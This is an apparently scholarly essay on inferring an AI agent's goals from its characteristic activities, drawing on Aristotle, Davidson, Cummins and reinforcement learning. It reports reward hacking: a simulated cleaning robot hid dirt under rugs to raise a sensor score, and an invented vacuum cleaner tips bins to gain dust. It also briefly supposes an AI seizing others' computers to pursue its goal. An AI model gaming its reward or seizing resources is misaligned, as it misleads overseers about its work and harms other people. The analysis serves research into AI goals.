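# Inferring an artificial agent's goals from its characteristic activities and capacities

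## What is being inferred: activity, capacity, function and goal

People often infer what a thing is for, or what it is aiming at, from what it typically does. A biologist studying an unfamiliar organ looks at what it does in the living animal and asks how the animal benefits. An archaeologist does much the same with a strange tool. Aristotle argued from the activity characteristic of human beings, their *ergon*, to the human good, and philosophers of biology, action and artificial intelligence have since developed their own versions of the inference. Artificial systems are an awkward case for all of these versions. Such a system has makers with purposes, users with other purposes and often a training process that shaped its behaviour, and we can't assume that the same end can be inferred from all three.

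### Four distinctions

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound with every beat, so a list of what it does would include both, but only pumping is its function. The function of a thing, or of one of its parts, is what it is for, in the sense that failing to do it counts as malfunction. A heart that thumped without moving blood would be malfunctioning, but one that pumped silently would not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), most philosophers of biology want an account of function to allow for malfunction in this way. They also want it to distinguish functions from accidental benefits, such as noses holding up glasses.

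A capacity is what a thing can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it is doing it. A knife in a drawer can cut, for example. We infer this capacity from seeing the knife cut or from inspecting its edge, because we can't observe the capacity directly. A thing can also have capacities that are not its functions. A bread knife can open a tin of paint, wedge a door or wound someone, though its maker intended none of these uses.

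A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is directed at. A knife has no goal in this sense, because when the loaf slips, the hand corrects and the knife does not. A thermostat set to 20 degrees does correct. It switches the heating on when the air is colder and off when the air is warmer, and if someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norbert Wiener and two colleagues argued in 1943 that talk of purpose in animals and machines meant nothing more than this, "purpose controlled by feed-back". Even on this minimal notion, a system's goal can differ from its function. If a builder fixes a thermostat above a radiator, it will hold the air around its sensor at 20 degrees while the rest of the room stays cold. That is the outcome its behaviour is directed at, although its function is to keep the whole room warm.

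The word "agent", as commonly used in computer science, does not help to draw these lines, because we can't infer anything about a machine's goals from the fact that it is an agent in this sense. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook, define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors. They describe a clock as a degenerate case, and add that the notion is a tool for analysing systems and does not divide the world into agents and everything else. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on the textbook, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots.

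### The inference as an argument

With the terms apart, the inference from activity to goal looks like this, where S is any system:

1. S characteristically does A.
2. Doing A exercises capacity C.
3. C serves end E.
4. So E is S's goal.

The argument is not valid as it stands, as the example of a knife shows. A knife characteristically cuts, cutting exercises the capacity of a hard, thin edge to part soft things, and that capacity serves an end, sliced bread. These premises are true, but the conclusion that sliced bread is the knife's goal is false. Lines 1 to 3 establish at most a function. Reaching line 4 requires a further premise, that S's own behaviour is directed at E, and this premise needs its own evidence.

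Each line calls for a separate test, and each has its own way of going wrong.

| Line | Step that tests it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. S characteristically does A | Choosing the activity that marks S as the kind of thing it is | The observer picks a by-product, such as the thump |
| 2. Doing A exercises C | Tracing the activity back to the capacities behind it | Different capacities can produce the same activity |
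| 3. C serves E | Looking at a history of selection, at makers and users, or at S's own upkeep | These can yield different ends |
| 4. E is S's goal | Changing the circumstances to see whether S still reaches E, then comparing E with rival goals | E is a side effect, or several goals fit equally well |

The verb "serves" in line 3 is the most ambiguous part of the inference. A capacity may serve an end because that end explains how the capacity came to exist, because somebody wants the end, or because the end keeps the system going. Someone who switches between these readings partway through the argument can reach conclusions that no single reading supports. Lines 1 and 2 raise a different problem for general-purpose models, which are AI models that can do many distinct tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained them for. Such a model may have no single activity to start from.

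### Explaining by ends

A teleological explanation explains something by the end it serves, as when we say that the heart contracts in order to move blood, or that a woman crossed the road in order to buy bread. Such explanations have had a bad reputation in science, for reasons that the biologist Ernst Mayr listed in 1988 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. Critics have suspected that they assume a special life force, conflict with mechanism, attribute minds to things that have none, and require causes that come after their effects.

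The last charge, backward causation, matters most for the logic of the inference. The woman buys her bread after she crosses the road, so the purchase seems to cause something that happened before it. The problem is worse if she finds the shop shut, because then the purchase never happens and so cannot have caused anything.

The standard answer is that the cause lies in the present or the past, and the end only identifies which cause it is. The woman set off because she wanted bread and believed that the shop sold it, and those two states would have moved her even if the shop had been shut. In the thermostat, the cause is the present gap between the reading and the setting. For parts of things, the cause is usually a history. According to *Function and Teleology*, the capacity of windscreen wipers to clear water explains why manufacturers fitted them to the car. Larry Wright gave the pattern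 a general form in the 1970s: the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there.

Hearts fit the pattern too, with natural selection in place of the manufacturer. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) explains that the pumping of ancestral hearts helped those ancestors survive and reproduce, and so helped bring about today's hearts, whereas the thumping contributed nothing. It also raises the objection that my heart's supposed goal is to pump my blood, while the history includes only the pumping of other people's. This is a good objection to identifying the goal with the past event. It has less force against someone who uses the history to pick out the kind of effect hearts are there for, and then says that my heart's function is to produce its own instance of that effect. The history supports a claim about function, but a claim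 about goals needs more, because the history alone cannot show that anything in my chest is now steering towards an outcome.

Not every philosopher accepts that teleology can be explained without appeal to future causes. *From Teleology to Backward Causation* (Poręba, 2024) treats the concept of teleology as a mixture of purposive action, a principle of reflection and backward causation. The inference discussed here doesn't require settling this dispute, because every example above has an earlier cause, and a person who ascribes a goal on the basis of that cause need not assume that later events cause earlier ones.

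### Goals with and without beliefs and desires

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the answer about the woman and her bread its best-known form in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Many of his contemporaries were convinced that a person's reasons could not cause anything, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with demolishing that consensus. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), Davidson held that an agent's primary reason consists of a pro-attitude, such as a want, and a belief, which together make the action intelligible and cause it. The lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* work through his example of a man who turns on a light and so unknowingly alerts a burglar. Only turning on the light was intentional, and the difference seems to lie entirely in what the man wanted and believed.

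Teleological theories of action reverse the order of explanation. In *Intentional Actions and Final Causes*, Huoranszki (2023) argues that behaviour is intentional when the agent performs it for the sake of some end, and that no inner cause is either necessary or sufficient for that. Davidson himself illustrated the well-known problem with treating inner causes as sufficient. A climber wants to be rid of the man on his rope and believes that letting go would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. Causal theorists therefore add that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way", and Huoranszki argues that nobody can say what the right way is without mentioning ends. He uses animals to argue that inner causes are not necessary either. If purposive behaviour required prior mental representations,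 spiders and bees would need them too, which he finds incredible.

The second family of theories looks easier to apply to machines because a teleological account can start from the pattern of behaviour. Davidson's account first requires showing that the machine has beliefs and desires, or states close to them, and philosophers disagree about whether any machine does. But because a teleological account does not require inner attitudes, it needs another way to distinguish behaviour directed at an end from a process that merely finishes in the same place each time. Rainwater reaches the valley from all over the hillside, for example, and nobody thinks it is trying to get there. The case of spiders also does not carry over to machines without further argument, since a spider is alive and has an evolutionary history, and a critic may hold that one of these facts makes its behaviour purposive.

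### A vacuum cleaner trained on dust

Machines have an advantage over spiders because engineers who produce a system's behaviour by training can record its history and inspect its present state, the two things the standard answer relies on. The relevant form of training here is reinforcement learning. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation, and *reward* is a number that scores how things go. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a small example of a robot whose policy is just a choice of which rooms to clean. If the rewards are 1 for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, a policy of cleaning the attic and the kitchen gets a total reward of 4.

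In realistic systems, the policy is implemented by a neural network, whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers called its *weights*. In each round of training, the system acts (at first more or less at random, to try things out), software computes the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. When training ends, the engineers usually freeze the weights. From then on, the system runs its policy without learning anything new, and no one needs to compute a reward. The rewards from training now affect the system's behavior only through the changes they caused in the weights.

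Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, carried out the procedure on a simulated cleaning robot. The robot moved around a grid of 25 squares, of which four were dirty and one held a disposal bin. It could carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. A sensor counted the squares that looked clean, including those where a rug covered dirt. Osei rewarded the robot for raising this count, with a small bonus for moving towards dirt or, when carrying dirt, towards the bin. After 500 training episodes, Osei switched off random exploration and ran the final policy. It scored 23 on the sensor, one short of the maximum, with two patches of dirt under rugs and none in the bin.

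The result comes from a single fixed layout, and the tallies differ by one. The grid goes from 20 clean squares to 23, a change of three, but Osei's accounting gives a change of two. This discrepancy does not affect the finding that there were no deliveries. Two hand-written policies also scored almost the same on the sensor over 20 layouts. One always hid the dirt and averaged 24.0, and the other always delivered it to the bin and averaged 23.9. Someone who saw only the scores could not have told which policy hid the dirt.

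In a footnote to the 1995 edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig warn that if a cleaning agent's success is measured by the dirt it cleans up, some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, the agent cleans up the dirt and maximises its score by "dumping it all on the floor, then cleaning it up again". They propose scoring the clean floor instead. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) cites the textbook for a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust to collect more, and treats the case as *reward hacking*, the exploitation of a flawed reward. The textbook's example concerns something slightly different, a *performance measure*, which is a standard that an outside observer applies to the agent. The 1995 edition says that this measure is not part of the agent's program and that an agent can often do well by it without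 any explicit knowledge of it. A high score on a measure is therefore weak evidence that the machine has that measure as a goal.

This example adapts the textbook's idea, but its details are invented. A company sells a robot vacuum cleaner as a device for keeping floors clean. The machine has wheels, a suction head, a camera and a bumper strong enough to push over a dustbin. The company trained its policy by reinforcement learning, with one point of reward for every gram of dust sucked in and nothing for the state of the floor afterwards. A few training rooms contained full dustbins, and runs in which the machine knocked one over earned more points. The company froze the weights before sale. In a customer's room with a full dustbin, the machine knocks the bin over and sucks up the dust that spills out. One owner runs the machine only to amuse a cat.

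The machine's activities are sucking up dust, tipping over bins, humming and entertaining the cat. Its capacities include all of these and no doubt others that it has not yet had occasion to use. The company would say its function is to clean floors, and the cat's owner would say it is to entertain the cat. The four-line argument gives its goal as either clean floors or grams of dust, depending on what one writes in line 3. These two goals predict nearly the same behaviour in a room without a dustbin, because the machine can take in dust there only by cleaning the floor.

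## Choosing the activity that characterises a system

The first line of the argument from activity to goal requires someone to pick which of the vacuum cleaner's activities marks it as the kind of thing it is. Aristotle had to make the same choice for human beings, who do many more things, and later writers have mostly defended or attacked his way of choosing.

### The function argument

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, is looking for the highest good that people can achieve by acting. Nearly everyone calls it happiness, he says, but they disagree about what happiness is. In chapter 7 of Book I he suggests that we could get a clearer account by first finding the human *ergon*, a word that many translators render as "function". Written out as premises, the argument goes roughly like this:

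1. If a thing has an ergon, as a flute-player or a sculptor does, its good lies in that ergon.
2. Human beings have an ergon, since carpenters and tanners have one, and so do eyes, hands and feet.
3. The human ergon is peculiar to human beings.
4. Nutrition and growth are not peculiar to them, because plants also feed and grow. Perception is not either, because horses and oxen also perceive.
5. That leaves an active life of the part of the soul that has reason, so this is the human ergon.
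6. A good member of a kind does well what any member of the kind does, as a good lyre-player plays the lyre well.
7. Doing something well means doing it with the appropriate excellence, or virtue.
8. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

Aristotle chooses the activity by elimination. He lists three kinds of life, rules out two because other living things share them, and keeps the third. The result depends heavily on the list, because an activity missing from it, such as laughing, cannot be chosen.

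Aristotle supports the claim that humans have an ergon, or function, with little more than rhetorical questions. Boise State University's teaching handout *The Function Argument (Ethics I.7)* (2021) fills the gap with two extra premises. It argues that it would be absurd to grant functions to craftsmen and bodily organs while denying one to the human beings who are those craftsmen and have those organs. "Absurd" seems too strong to me, or at least it needs an argument, since a heap of spare parts has no function even though every part in it does. Korsgaard's *Aristotle's Function Argument* (2008) reports W. F. R. Hardie's objection that we may not assume a human function unless we are prepared to say that man is an instrument designed for some use. This is less of a problem for machines, since people do design them for uses, but knowing a designer's purpose is not enough to identify which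 of a machine's activities is the characteristic one.

Korsgaard also reports Peter Glassen's objection that someone who does the characteristic human activity well may be a good human being, but it doesn't follow that this is good *for* that person. Aristotle's good horse carries its rider and stands its ground against the enemy, but a skittish horse might have a better life away from war. In *The Human Good*, Korsgaard avoids some of the trouble with a thinner sense of "good for", in which something is good for a thing if it tends to maintain or promote the thing's ability to serve its function. Oil is good for a pruning knife in this sense, though the knife has no interest in pruning. Knowing what is good for a machine would therefore not show that the machine is aiming at anything.

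According to Lee, in *The Function Argument in the Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle's parallel argument in the *Eudemian Ethics* reaches its conclusion about happiness without relying on a human function. Inferring an agent's goal from its characteristic activity, however, requires identifying that activity first.

### Four criteria

Plato had already proposed a simpler test in the *Republic*, where Socrates says that the end of a thing is what only that thing can do, or what it does better than anything else. We can see only with the eyes and hear only with the ears. We can cut a vine branch with a dagger or a chisel, but a pruning hook does it better.

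Baker (2015), in *The Concept of Ergon*, points out that Plato words the test in two ways and treats them as equivalent. In one version, the ergon of a horse is what a person can do only with a horse, or best with one. In the other, a thing's ergon is what only that thing does, or what it does best, with no reference to a user. The two versions can give different answers for a machine that acts without supervision, since its owners may use it for a purpose that has little to do with what the machine itself does.

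On both versions, a thing's ergon depends on what else exists. If someone invents secateurs that cut vines more cleanly, the pruning hook loses its ergon even though the hook itself has not changed.

Plato's test contains two criteria, uniqueness and being best. Two other common criteria are frequency and explanation. People often mean frequency when they say that something "typically" does this or that. The explanatory criterion selects the activity that accounts for most of the thing's other features. These four criteria can select very different activities, as the example of a domestic cat shows.

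| Criterion | Activity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | Sleeping | It takes up more of the day than anything else |
| Unique to the kind | Miaowing at people for food | Other animals beg, but they don't miaow |
| Done best by the kind | Turning over in a fall to land on its feet | Rats can do it too, but cats have a fair claim to be the best at it |
| Explains other features | Stalking small prey | It accounts for the retractable claws, the whiskers, the quiet tread and the good night vision |

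Frequency is the easiest criterion to apply, because it only requires counting, but it gives poor results for anything that is idle most of the time. A fire extinguisher may never put out a fire. The explanatory criterion seems to me the best of the four. A well-fed cat may hardly ever hunt, weasels hunt mice too, and a barn owl may be better at it, so none of the other criteria would identify hunting as the cat's characteristic activity. Yet hunting explains much of a cat's body. However, one must know a lot about a thing to apply this criterion, and the answer can vary with the features one sets out to explain.

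### What is unique may not be important

Aristotle identifies the human function by eliminating activities that humans share with other living things, and his critics have focused on this appeal to uniqueness. Bernard Williams, whom Korsgaard quotes, observed that someone who looked without preconceptions for what distinguishes humans from other animals might end up telling people to spend as much time as possible making fire, or to kill things for fun. Robert Nozick asked whether people should devote themselves to inventing jokes if a sense of humour turned out to be their only unique trait.

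If dolphins or Martians turned out to reason, reasoning would no longer be peculiar to humans, but it is hard to believe that this discovery would change the human function. Thomas Nagel questioned the assumption that the human function consists of only one activity. He suggested that human flourishing may more plausibly involve all of our essential capacities working well.

Pruss (2025), in *Aristotle on flourishing*, accepts that distinctiveness gives a good answer for humans but argues that it fails for other organisms. Cats and bears have distinctive features, but they seem to flourish mainly by growing, feeding, hunting, sensing and reproducing, which many other animals also do. One might reply that there are only three kinds of organism (plants, brute animals and rational animals) and that perception is distinctive of brute animals. Pruss answers that distinctiveness still fails for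 plants, which flourish by growing and reproducing, as animals also do.

Henchey (2016) argues in *Happiness as a Natural and Ethical Goal in Aristotle* that Aristotle used one consistent theory of natural goals in both his biology and his ethics. If he is right, cats and bears are fair counterexamples to Aristotle's argument, and it is harder to defend the argument by saying that it was only ever about human beings.

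Pruss suggests that an organism's nature ranks its functions, so the most important one need not be distinctive. This gives the right result for cats, but an observer still has to discover the ranking, and his short post does not propose a method. The explanatory criterion could provide one. It would rank hunting above miaowing because more of the cat depends on hunting.

### Function as a way of doing things

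Korsgaard defends Aristotle by distinguishing a thing's purpose, which she takes to be what it does, from its function, or how it does it. A radio, for example, broadcasts music, carries advertising and warns people of emergencies. It does all of this by making electromagnetic waves audible, which is its function.

On this reading, human beings do things by making rational choices. People make fire and tell jokes by choosing to, for reasons, so reason is no longer one item on the same list as those activities. This is a good answer to Williams and Nozick, whose examples are all things that humans do, whereas Korsgaard's Aristotle is asking how they do them. It also helps with Nagel's point, because if rational choice is how humans do everything, it leaves out none of their activities.

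Rachel Barney, whom Baker quotes, also defines function without reference to a designer's purpose. She takes a thing's function to be the activity proper to it or characteristic of it. Boyle's related view, in *Essentially Rational Animals*, is that rationality transforms all of our principal mental powers and so makes human minds different in kind from those of other animals. If so, human perception itself differs from a horse's, rather than being the same power with reasoning added.

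*Transformative Theories of Rationality*, the abstract of a talk from Washington University in St. Louis, rejects this. The speaker argues that if other animals do not perceive in precisely the sense in which we do, they do not perceive at all. The disagreement matters because if human perception is the same power that a horse has, reason looks more like an addition to it, and Williams can ask again why this addition should count for more than the others.

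Williams also objected that people use intelligence to destroy as well as to build, and that awareness of other people's feelings is a precondition of cruelty as well as of kindness. Korsgaard's answer relies on a demanding idea of rational activity, in which the action expresses the agent's conception of what is worth doing for the sake of what. I am not sure this excludes a torturer, who also makes choices and may have such a conception. Whether the activity is morally good matters less, though, to someone who wants to identify it.

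A more practical difficulty is deciding how finely to describe the way a thing works. Korsgaard observes that an abacus and an electronic calculator are both calculators although they work differently, and she uses such cases to show that a thing's form is not its structure. But if a thing's function is how it works, the two would seem to have different functions, unless we describe how they work so broadly that the difference disappears. Korsgaard describes the computer in this broad way. It can process words, play chess and write music, and its function is roughly to store and retrieve information according to a program. Because this description fits every use of the machine, we can't infer from it whether the machine is now trying to win a game.

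### Why the kind comes first

All of these proposals assume that we already know what kind of thing we are looking at. The philosopher Michael Thompson explained why we can hardly avoid this assumption, at least for living things. He studied sentences such as "the cat has four legs", which he called natural-historical judgements. Such a sentence describes a life form, the way of living that belongs to the species, and an individual can fall short of it. A cat that has lost a leg in an accident therefore doesn't make the sentence false. The sentence isn't a statistical claim about most cats either. In Thompson's example, it is true that the mayfly breeds shortly before it dies, even though most mayflies die before breeding.

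Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), used these judgements as a basis for evaluation, and argued that we evaluate human action and character in the same general way. On her account, not every departure from the species norm is a defect. A peacock without a bright tail is defective because the tail plays a part in how peacocks live, whereas a blue tit without the blue patch on its head is merely unusual because the patch plays no such part. In plants and animals, the features that matter are those that contribute to survival and reproduction, while human ends go beyond these. Foot therefore needs a way to tell functions from accidents, and it is not entirely clear what hers is.

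We need the life form to make any of these judgements. Someone who had only ever seen one cat, which had three legs, could not tell by examining it whether a leg was missing. Thompson thought that even a description of what an organism is doing depends on its life form. An amoeba reproduces by dividing, but a very similar process in a skin cell is part of growth or repair. Nobody could tell which was happening by looking at the dividing cell alone.

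Machines do not have life forms. The New Atlantis' *AI Will Seem to Be Alive* puts a Waymo self-driving car in the same class as a chair and a screwdriver, which have a function that people impose on them and no distinctive way of flourishing. The essay allows that this could change, for example if a colony of robots on an asteroid built further colonies, adapted them to new surroundings and evolved beyond what its programmers expected. An ordinary machine, though, belongs to several kinds at once, and nothing in nature determines which of them we should use.

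### Activities that are their own end

Once we have chosen an activity, we still need to know whether the end is the activity itself or a separate product, a distinction Aristotle draws in the opening lines of the *Ethics*. Shipbuilding, for example, aims at a ship, while a flute-player's playing need not leave anything behind.

Baker argues that an ergon can be a product as well as an activity. Most scholars have taken it to be an activity in every case, so that a shoemaker's ergon is making shoes. But when Aristotle names the ergon of a shoemaker or a housebuilder, he names a shoe or a house, and Plato does much the same. The ergon of an eye, however, is seeing. Baker thinks that this is a single concept with different kinds of instance, and compares it with a limit. The limit of a plane is a line and the limit of a line is a point, yet "limit" means the same thing both times. He adds that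 the best thing a sculptor can achieve is presumably a sculpture, so "sculpting well" would be an odd answer to Aristotle's question about the best achievement.

This affects the third line of the inference, that a capacity serves some end. We should look for an end outside the activity when we observe a shoemaker, but a flute-player's activity may have no such end. An observer who assumes that every activity has a product might mistake using up breath for the flute-player's goal.

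Peli Grietzer applies a similar idea to AI agents in *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient. He argues that rational people do not have goals and rational AIs should not either. Instead, AIs should take part in *practices*, which are networks of actions, dispositions, resources and standards for judging actions. In the practices that interest him, actions that score well by the practice's standards reliably lead to more such actions later. His slogan for acting within such a practice is "promote x x-ingly".

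Grietzer's main example is mathematics. He draws on an essay in which the mathematician Terence Tao suggests that the best mathematics belongs to a larger story and leads to more good mathematics. A mathematician who works this way wants mathematics to flourish and tries to bring that about by doing mathematics well. Grietzer thinks we can't separate her means from her ends without distorting what she is doing.

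He also sketches a decision rule for qualities such as kindness, which apply to every activity. The value of an action is the sum of two terms, one that increases with how kind the action is and another that increases with how kind the agent can expect its later actions to be if it takes this one. Both terms have an upper limit, and the limit on the second is lower. Suppose the first term runs from 0 to 10 and the second from 0 to 3. An action that scores 7 for present kindness and 3 for future kindness beats one that scores 9 and 0. But an action that scores only 1 for present kindness can never total more than 4, however much kindness it would lead to. The agent will therefore sacrifice a little present kindness for the sake of future kindness, but not a great deal.

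I don't think this removes goals. The second term makes the agent sensitive to an outcome, future kindness, and an agent that steers towards an outcome has a goal in the sense used here. The rule only limits how the agent pursues that goal. This limit still matters to an observer. A system that does mathematics mathematically and one whose goal is to maximise the amount of mathematics might write the same proofs for years. Their behaviour would diverge once the second found a non-mathematical way to get more mathematics, such as seizing other people's computers.

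In his Gradient essay, Grietzer acknowledges that it is difficult to say what counts as a mathematical action. Opening a programming tool to check a proof presumably counts. He asks whether searching the web for papers or harvesting the Earth for computing power also does, and concludes that the prospects for a natural boundary are good but not simple. He supports this with philosophical argument rather than experiments, so it remains open whether training would produce an agent that respects such a boundary.

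### Weights, product or deployed system

A reader of The Gradient complained that Grietzer never asks what the nature of the machine is. The complaint is fair, and a machine's nature is not obvious even for ordinary commercial systems. Suppose a hotel chain builds a booking agent on a general-purpose model rented from an AI company. The chain adds a *harness*, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. A guest asks to move a reservation from Friday to Saturday, and the agent moves it.

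Three descriptions of what the system has just done are all true of the same few seconds. As a set of weights, it has repeatedly turned text into probabilities for what text should come next. As the AI company's product, an assistant, it has followed an instruction. As deployed, with the harness and access to the hotel's records, it has changed a booking.

The four criteria give different results depending on which description we start from. Changing dates may be what the booking agent does most often, but other customers may use the same weights for far longer to write computer code. Holding a conversation may be unique to the agent among the hotel's software, but it is hardly unique among language models. Handling reservations explains why the harness has a tool for reading the hotel's calendar, but it explains very little about the weights, which existed before the hotel chain became a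 customer. Korsgaard's idea of function as a way of working seems to fit the weights best, but it has the same weakness there as in her computer example, because the system produces text in the same way whatever the text is for.

Mistakes come from changing the kind of system being explained halfway through. Suppose an instruction in the harness makes the booking agent refuse a refund. An observer who concludes that the model wants to save hotels money is mistaken, because the same weights would grant refunds freely under a different instruction. It is also a mistake to conclude that the booking agent is only trying to predict text on the grounds that engineers trained the weights to do so. That ignores what the harness adds and any later training.

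I doubt that there is a single right kind for a machine, but one kind usually suits the question being asked. A developer who wants to know whether a model would be safe in a new product should study the weights, since the new product will contain them. A hotel guest who wants to know whether the hotel's agent will honour a cancellation should ask about the deployed system. If we ascribe a goal without naming the kind, the ascription is hard to check, because evidence about the hotel's agent can look like evidence about every other product that runs on the same weights.

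### The vacuum cleaner

As a product, the vacuum cleaner characteristically cleans floors, which is what the company sells it to do. As a cat toy in the cat owner's flat, it characteristically moves about in a way that cats enjoy. As a trained policy in a body, it characteristically sucks up dust. I would choose this last description to find the machine's own goal, because it explains the most: it accounts for the suction head, the ordinary cleaning and also the tipping of bins, which "cleaning floors" does not explain. Uniqueness would be a bad guide, since it might well favour tipping bins, which few other household appliances do. But the description leaves open whether the machine is more like the flute-player, and sucks up dust as an end in itself, or more like the shoemaker, and sucks up dust to produce a clean floor.

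## From the activity to the capacities it exercises

The second line of the argument is that a thing's characteristic activity exercises some capacity. This must be true in one sense, because a thing is able to do whatever it does. If a vacuum cleaner sucks up dust on Monday, it is able to suck up dust on Monday. But people who ascribe capacities usually want to know what the thing would do in other circumstances, and Monday's success doesn't establish that the vacuum cleaner would suck up dust in a different room on Tuesday.

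### From performances to a capacity

On the simple conditional analysis, a thing has the capacity to do A if and only if it would do A if conditions C held. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) treats dispositions such as the solubility of sugar in much this way. Each performance is evidence for the capacity, because it is a case in which C held and A followed. A sugar lump that nobody ever puts in water can still be soluble, because it would dissolve if somebody did.

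The simple analysis fails for a working smoke alarm whose vents somebody has taped over. The alarm would not sound if smoke filled the room, so the analysis implies that it lacks the capacity to respond to smoke. Yet nothing is wrong with the alarm, and nobody would call peeling off the tape a repair. Philosophers say that the tape *masks* the capacity.

Now suppose the vents are clear, but a loose wire comes away whenever anyone presses the test button. Pressing the button removes the alarm's capacity to sound, so the silence that follows is misleading about what the alarm could do a second earlier. The philosopher C. B. Martin made such cases famous in the 1990s with a device that senses contact with a live wire and instantly cuts off the current. The device can also work in reverse and make a dead wire live on contact, so the test finds a capacity that the wire lacked until the test began.

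If the conditions include "and nothing interferes", the interferences must be described independently of whether the alarm sounds. Otherwise "interferes" could cover anything that stops the alarm from sounding, and the analysis would mean only that the alarm would sound unless it didn't. *Capacities and Natures* restricts the conditional to situations in which certain background conditions hold. It also adds a fact about the thing that may change over time, because a poker, for example, can sear wood only when it is hot. On this proposal, a capacity claim combines the conditional with that fact.

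We therefore have to decide which facts belong to the agent and which belong to the conditions of the test. A customer in a shop would count a robot with a flat battery as able to clean the kitchen, because charging the battery is part of normal use, but someone whose guests arrive in five minutes would not.

### Fire and medicine

In Book Theta of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle divides capacities, or powers, by what they can produce. Fire can only heat, but medicine can produce health or disease, because someone who understands health also understands what it is to lack it. For example, a doctor who knows which dose cures a patient will often know which dose would kill. Aristotle holds that capacities involving a rational account of their object can produce opposite results, while the others produce only one.

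Chapter 5 of the same book explains how this affects their exercise. When fire meets something it can heat, in the right conditions, it must heat it. Medicine can't work this way, because a doctor's knowledge would then have to make any patient within reach well and ill at the same time. So something other than the knowledge must determine which result follows, and Aristotle says this is desire or choice.

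He also has an answer to the case of the taped smoke alarm. He says we don't need to add "if nothing external prevents it", because a capacity is always a capacity to act in certain conditions, and those conditions already exclude external obstacles. But a tester still has to find out what the conditions are.

If a capacity can produce opposite results, observing it does not reveal the goal an agent uses it for. A prescription may show that a doctor knows a lot about the heart without showing that she wants the patient to live. Even a successful cure doesn't prove that she does, since a poisoner might cure a patient to be trusted with his medicine later. Likewise, a program that can find a security flaw in other software can help its user fix the flaw or exploit it.

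Aristotle thinks that medicine, which can produce both health and disease, is concerned with health in its own right and with disease only as the absence of health. We may therefore be able to infer from the capacity what medicine is for, but not what a particular doctor is trying to do with it.

### The power to refrain

Anthony Kenny, in the 1970s, and Helen Steward, more recently, developed the idea of a *two-way power*, a power to act or to refrain. This contrast differs slightly from Aristotle's, since refraining from healing someone is not the same as harming them. Dry wood burns when all the conditions for burning are present, but a person who speaks Welsh can stay silent in a room full of Welsh speakers. Not all capacities that involve reason work this way, because the same person can't choose not to understand a Welsh sentence she hears clearly.

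Steward holds that agency is a two-way power and that many animals have it. In her view, an agent could have refrained from an action at the time, and she concludes that there could be no agents if earlier events had already settled everything that happens. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier proposes a related notion for AI research, in which an agent is a system that things can be "up to".

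It is hard to see what would count as evidence of refraining. A thermostat that leaves the heating off on a warm day isn't refraining from anything. Acting only once when put in the same conditions twice is weak evidence, because chance can produce the same result. A die can land differently on each throw, and a language model can give different replies to the same prompt because the software around it often picks each piece of text partly at random. To count as refraining, the inactivity would have to depend on something that the system wants or has reason to do. An observer who tries to establish that has already begun to ascribe goals, so the power to refrain doesn't help much in inferring them.

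### What a part contributes to the whole

Many capacities are too complicated to understand without taking apart the thing that has them. Cummins describes a method for doing this and illustrates it with an assembly line. Suppose the line makes torches.

1. Choose a capacity of the whole. The line can turn a heap of parts into working torches.
2. Divide it into simpler capacities. One machine can drop a battery into a tube, another can fit a bulb, and another can screw on a cap.
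3. Describe how they fit together. The battery has to go in before the cap goes on, and when the machines do their jobs in the right order, a torch comes out.
4. Identify the functions. The battery machine's function is to insert batteries, because its capacity to do so helps to explain the line's capacity to make torches.

The function of a part *x* in a system *s* is to do F, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to do G, if and only if *x* can do F in *s* and the analysis adequately explains the capacity to do G partly by citing *x*'s ability to do F. Here *x* is the battery machine, F is inserting batteries and G is making torches. Philosophers often call what a part contributes to a capacity of the whole its *causal-role function*. The term implies nothing about why the part is there.

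The battery machine also gives off heat, which is irrelevant to how the line makes torches. But if the owners want to know how the line keeps their shed from freezing, the heat has a function in that analysis. The method assigns functions only after someone has chosen a capacity to explain.

Cummins accepts that we can reason from an activity to the part responsible for it, as when a botanist infers from photosynthesis that a plant contains chlorophyll. He regards this as an inference to the best explanation, which can be mistaken when something else could do the same job. If blood is circulating, we can infer that something is circulating it, but not necessarily a heart, since surgeons have used artificial pumps.

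Cummins denies, however, that a natural thing's function explains why it is there, which Larry Wright's pattern requires. He imagines a stone that fell from a ruined building and lodged in a mosaic, where its shadow happens to show the time. Local people have used it as a sundial for centuries, but nobody put it there for that purpose. He also argues that a part can have a function without benefiting anyone. If flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, a function of their wings would still be to enable them to fly. An observer could therefore analyze a pigeon's flight perfectly without learning what end it serves.

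### Clouds, hearts and can openers

This method is so permissive that it may let us find functions everywhere. Cummins considers the circulatory system's sounds, which combine into a throbbing noise. The heartbeat explains the throb, so the heart seems to have the function of making a noise.

Cummins replies that some analyses explain much more than others. An analysis is more interesting if the capacities of the parts are simpler than that of the whole and different in kind, and if the explanation relies heavily on how the parts are organised. The heart's throbbing explains the system's throbbing with hardly any appeal to organisation, so there is little point in talking about functions there. He admits that this makes functions a matter of degree, and that philosophers may find this disappointing.

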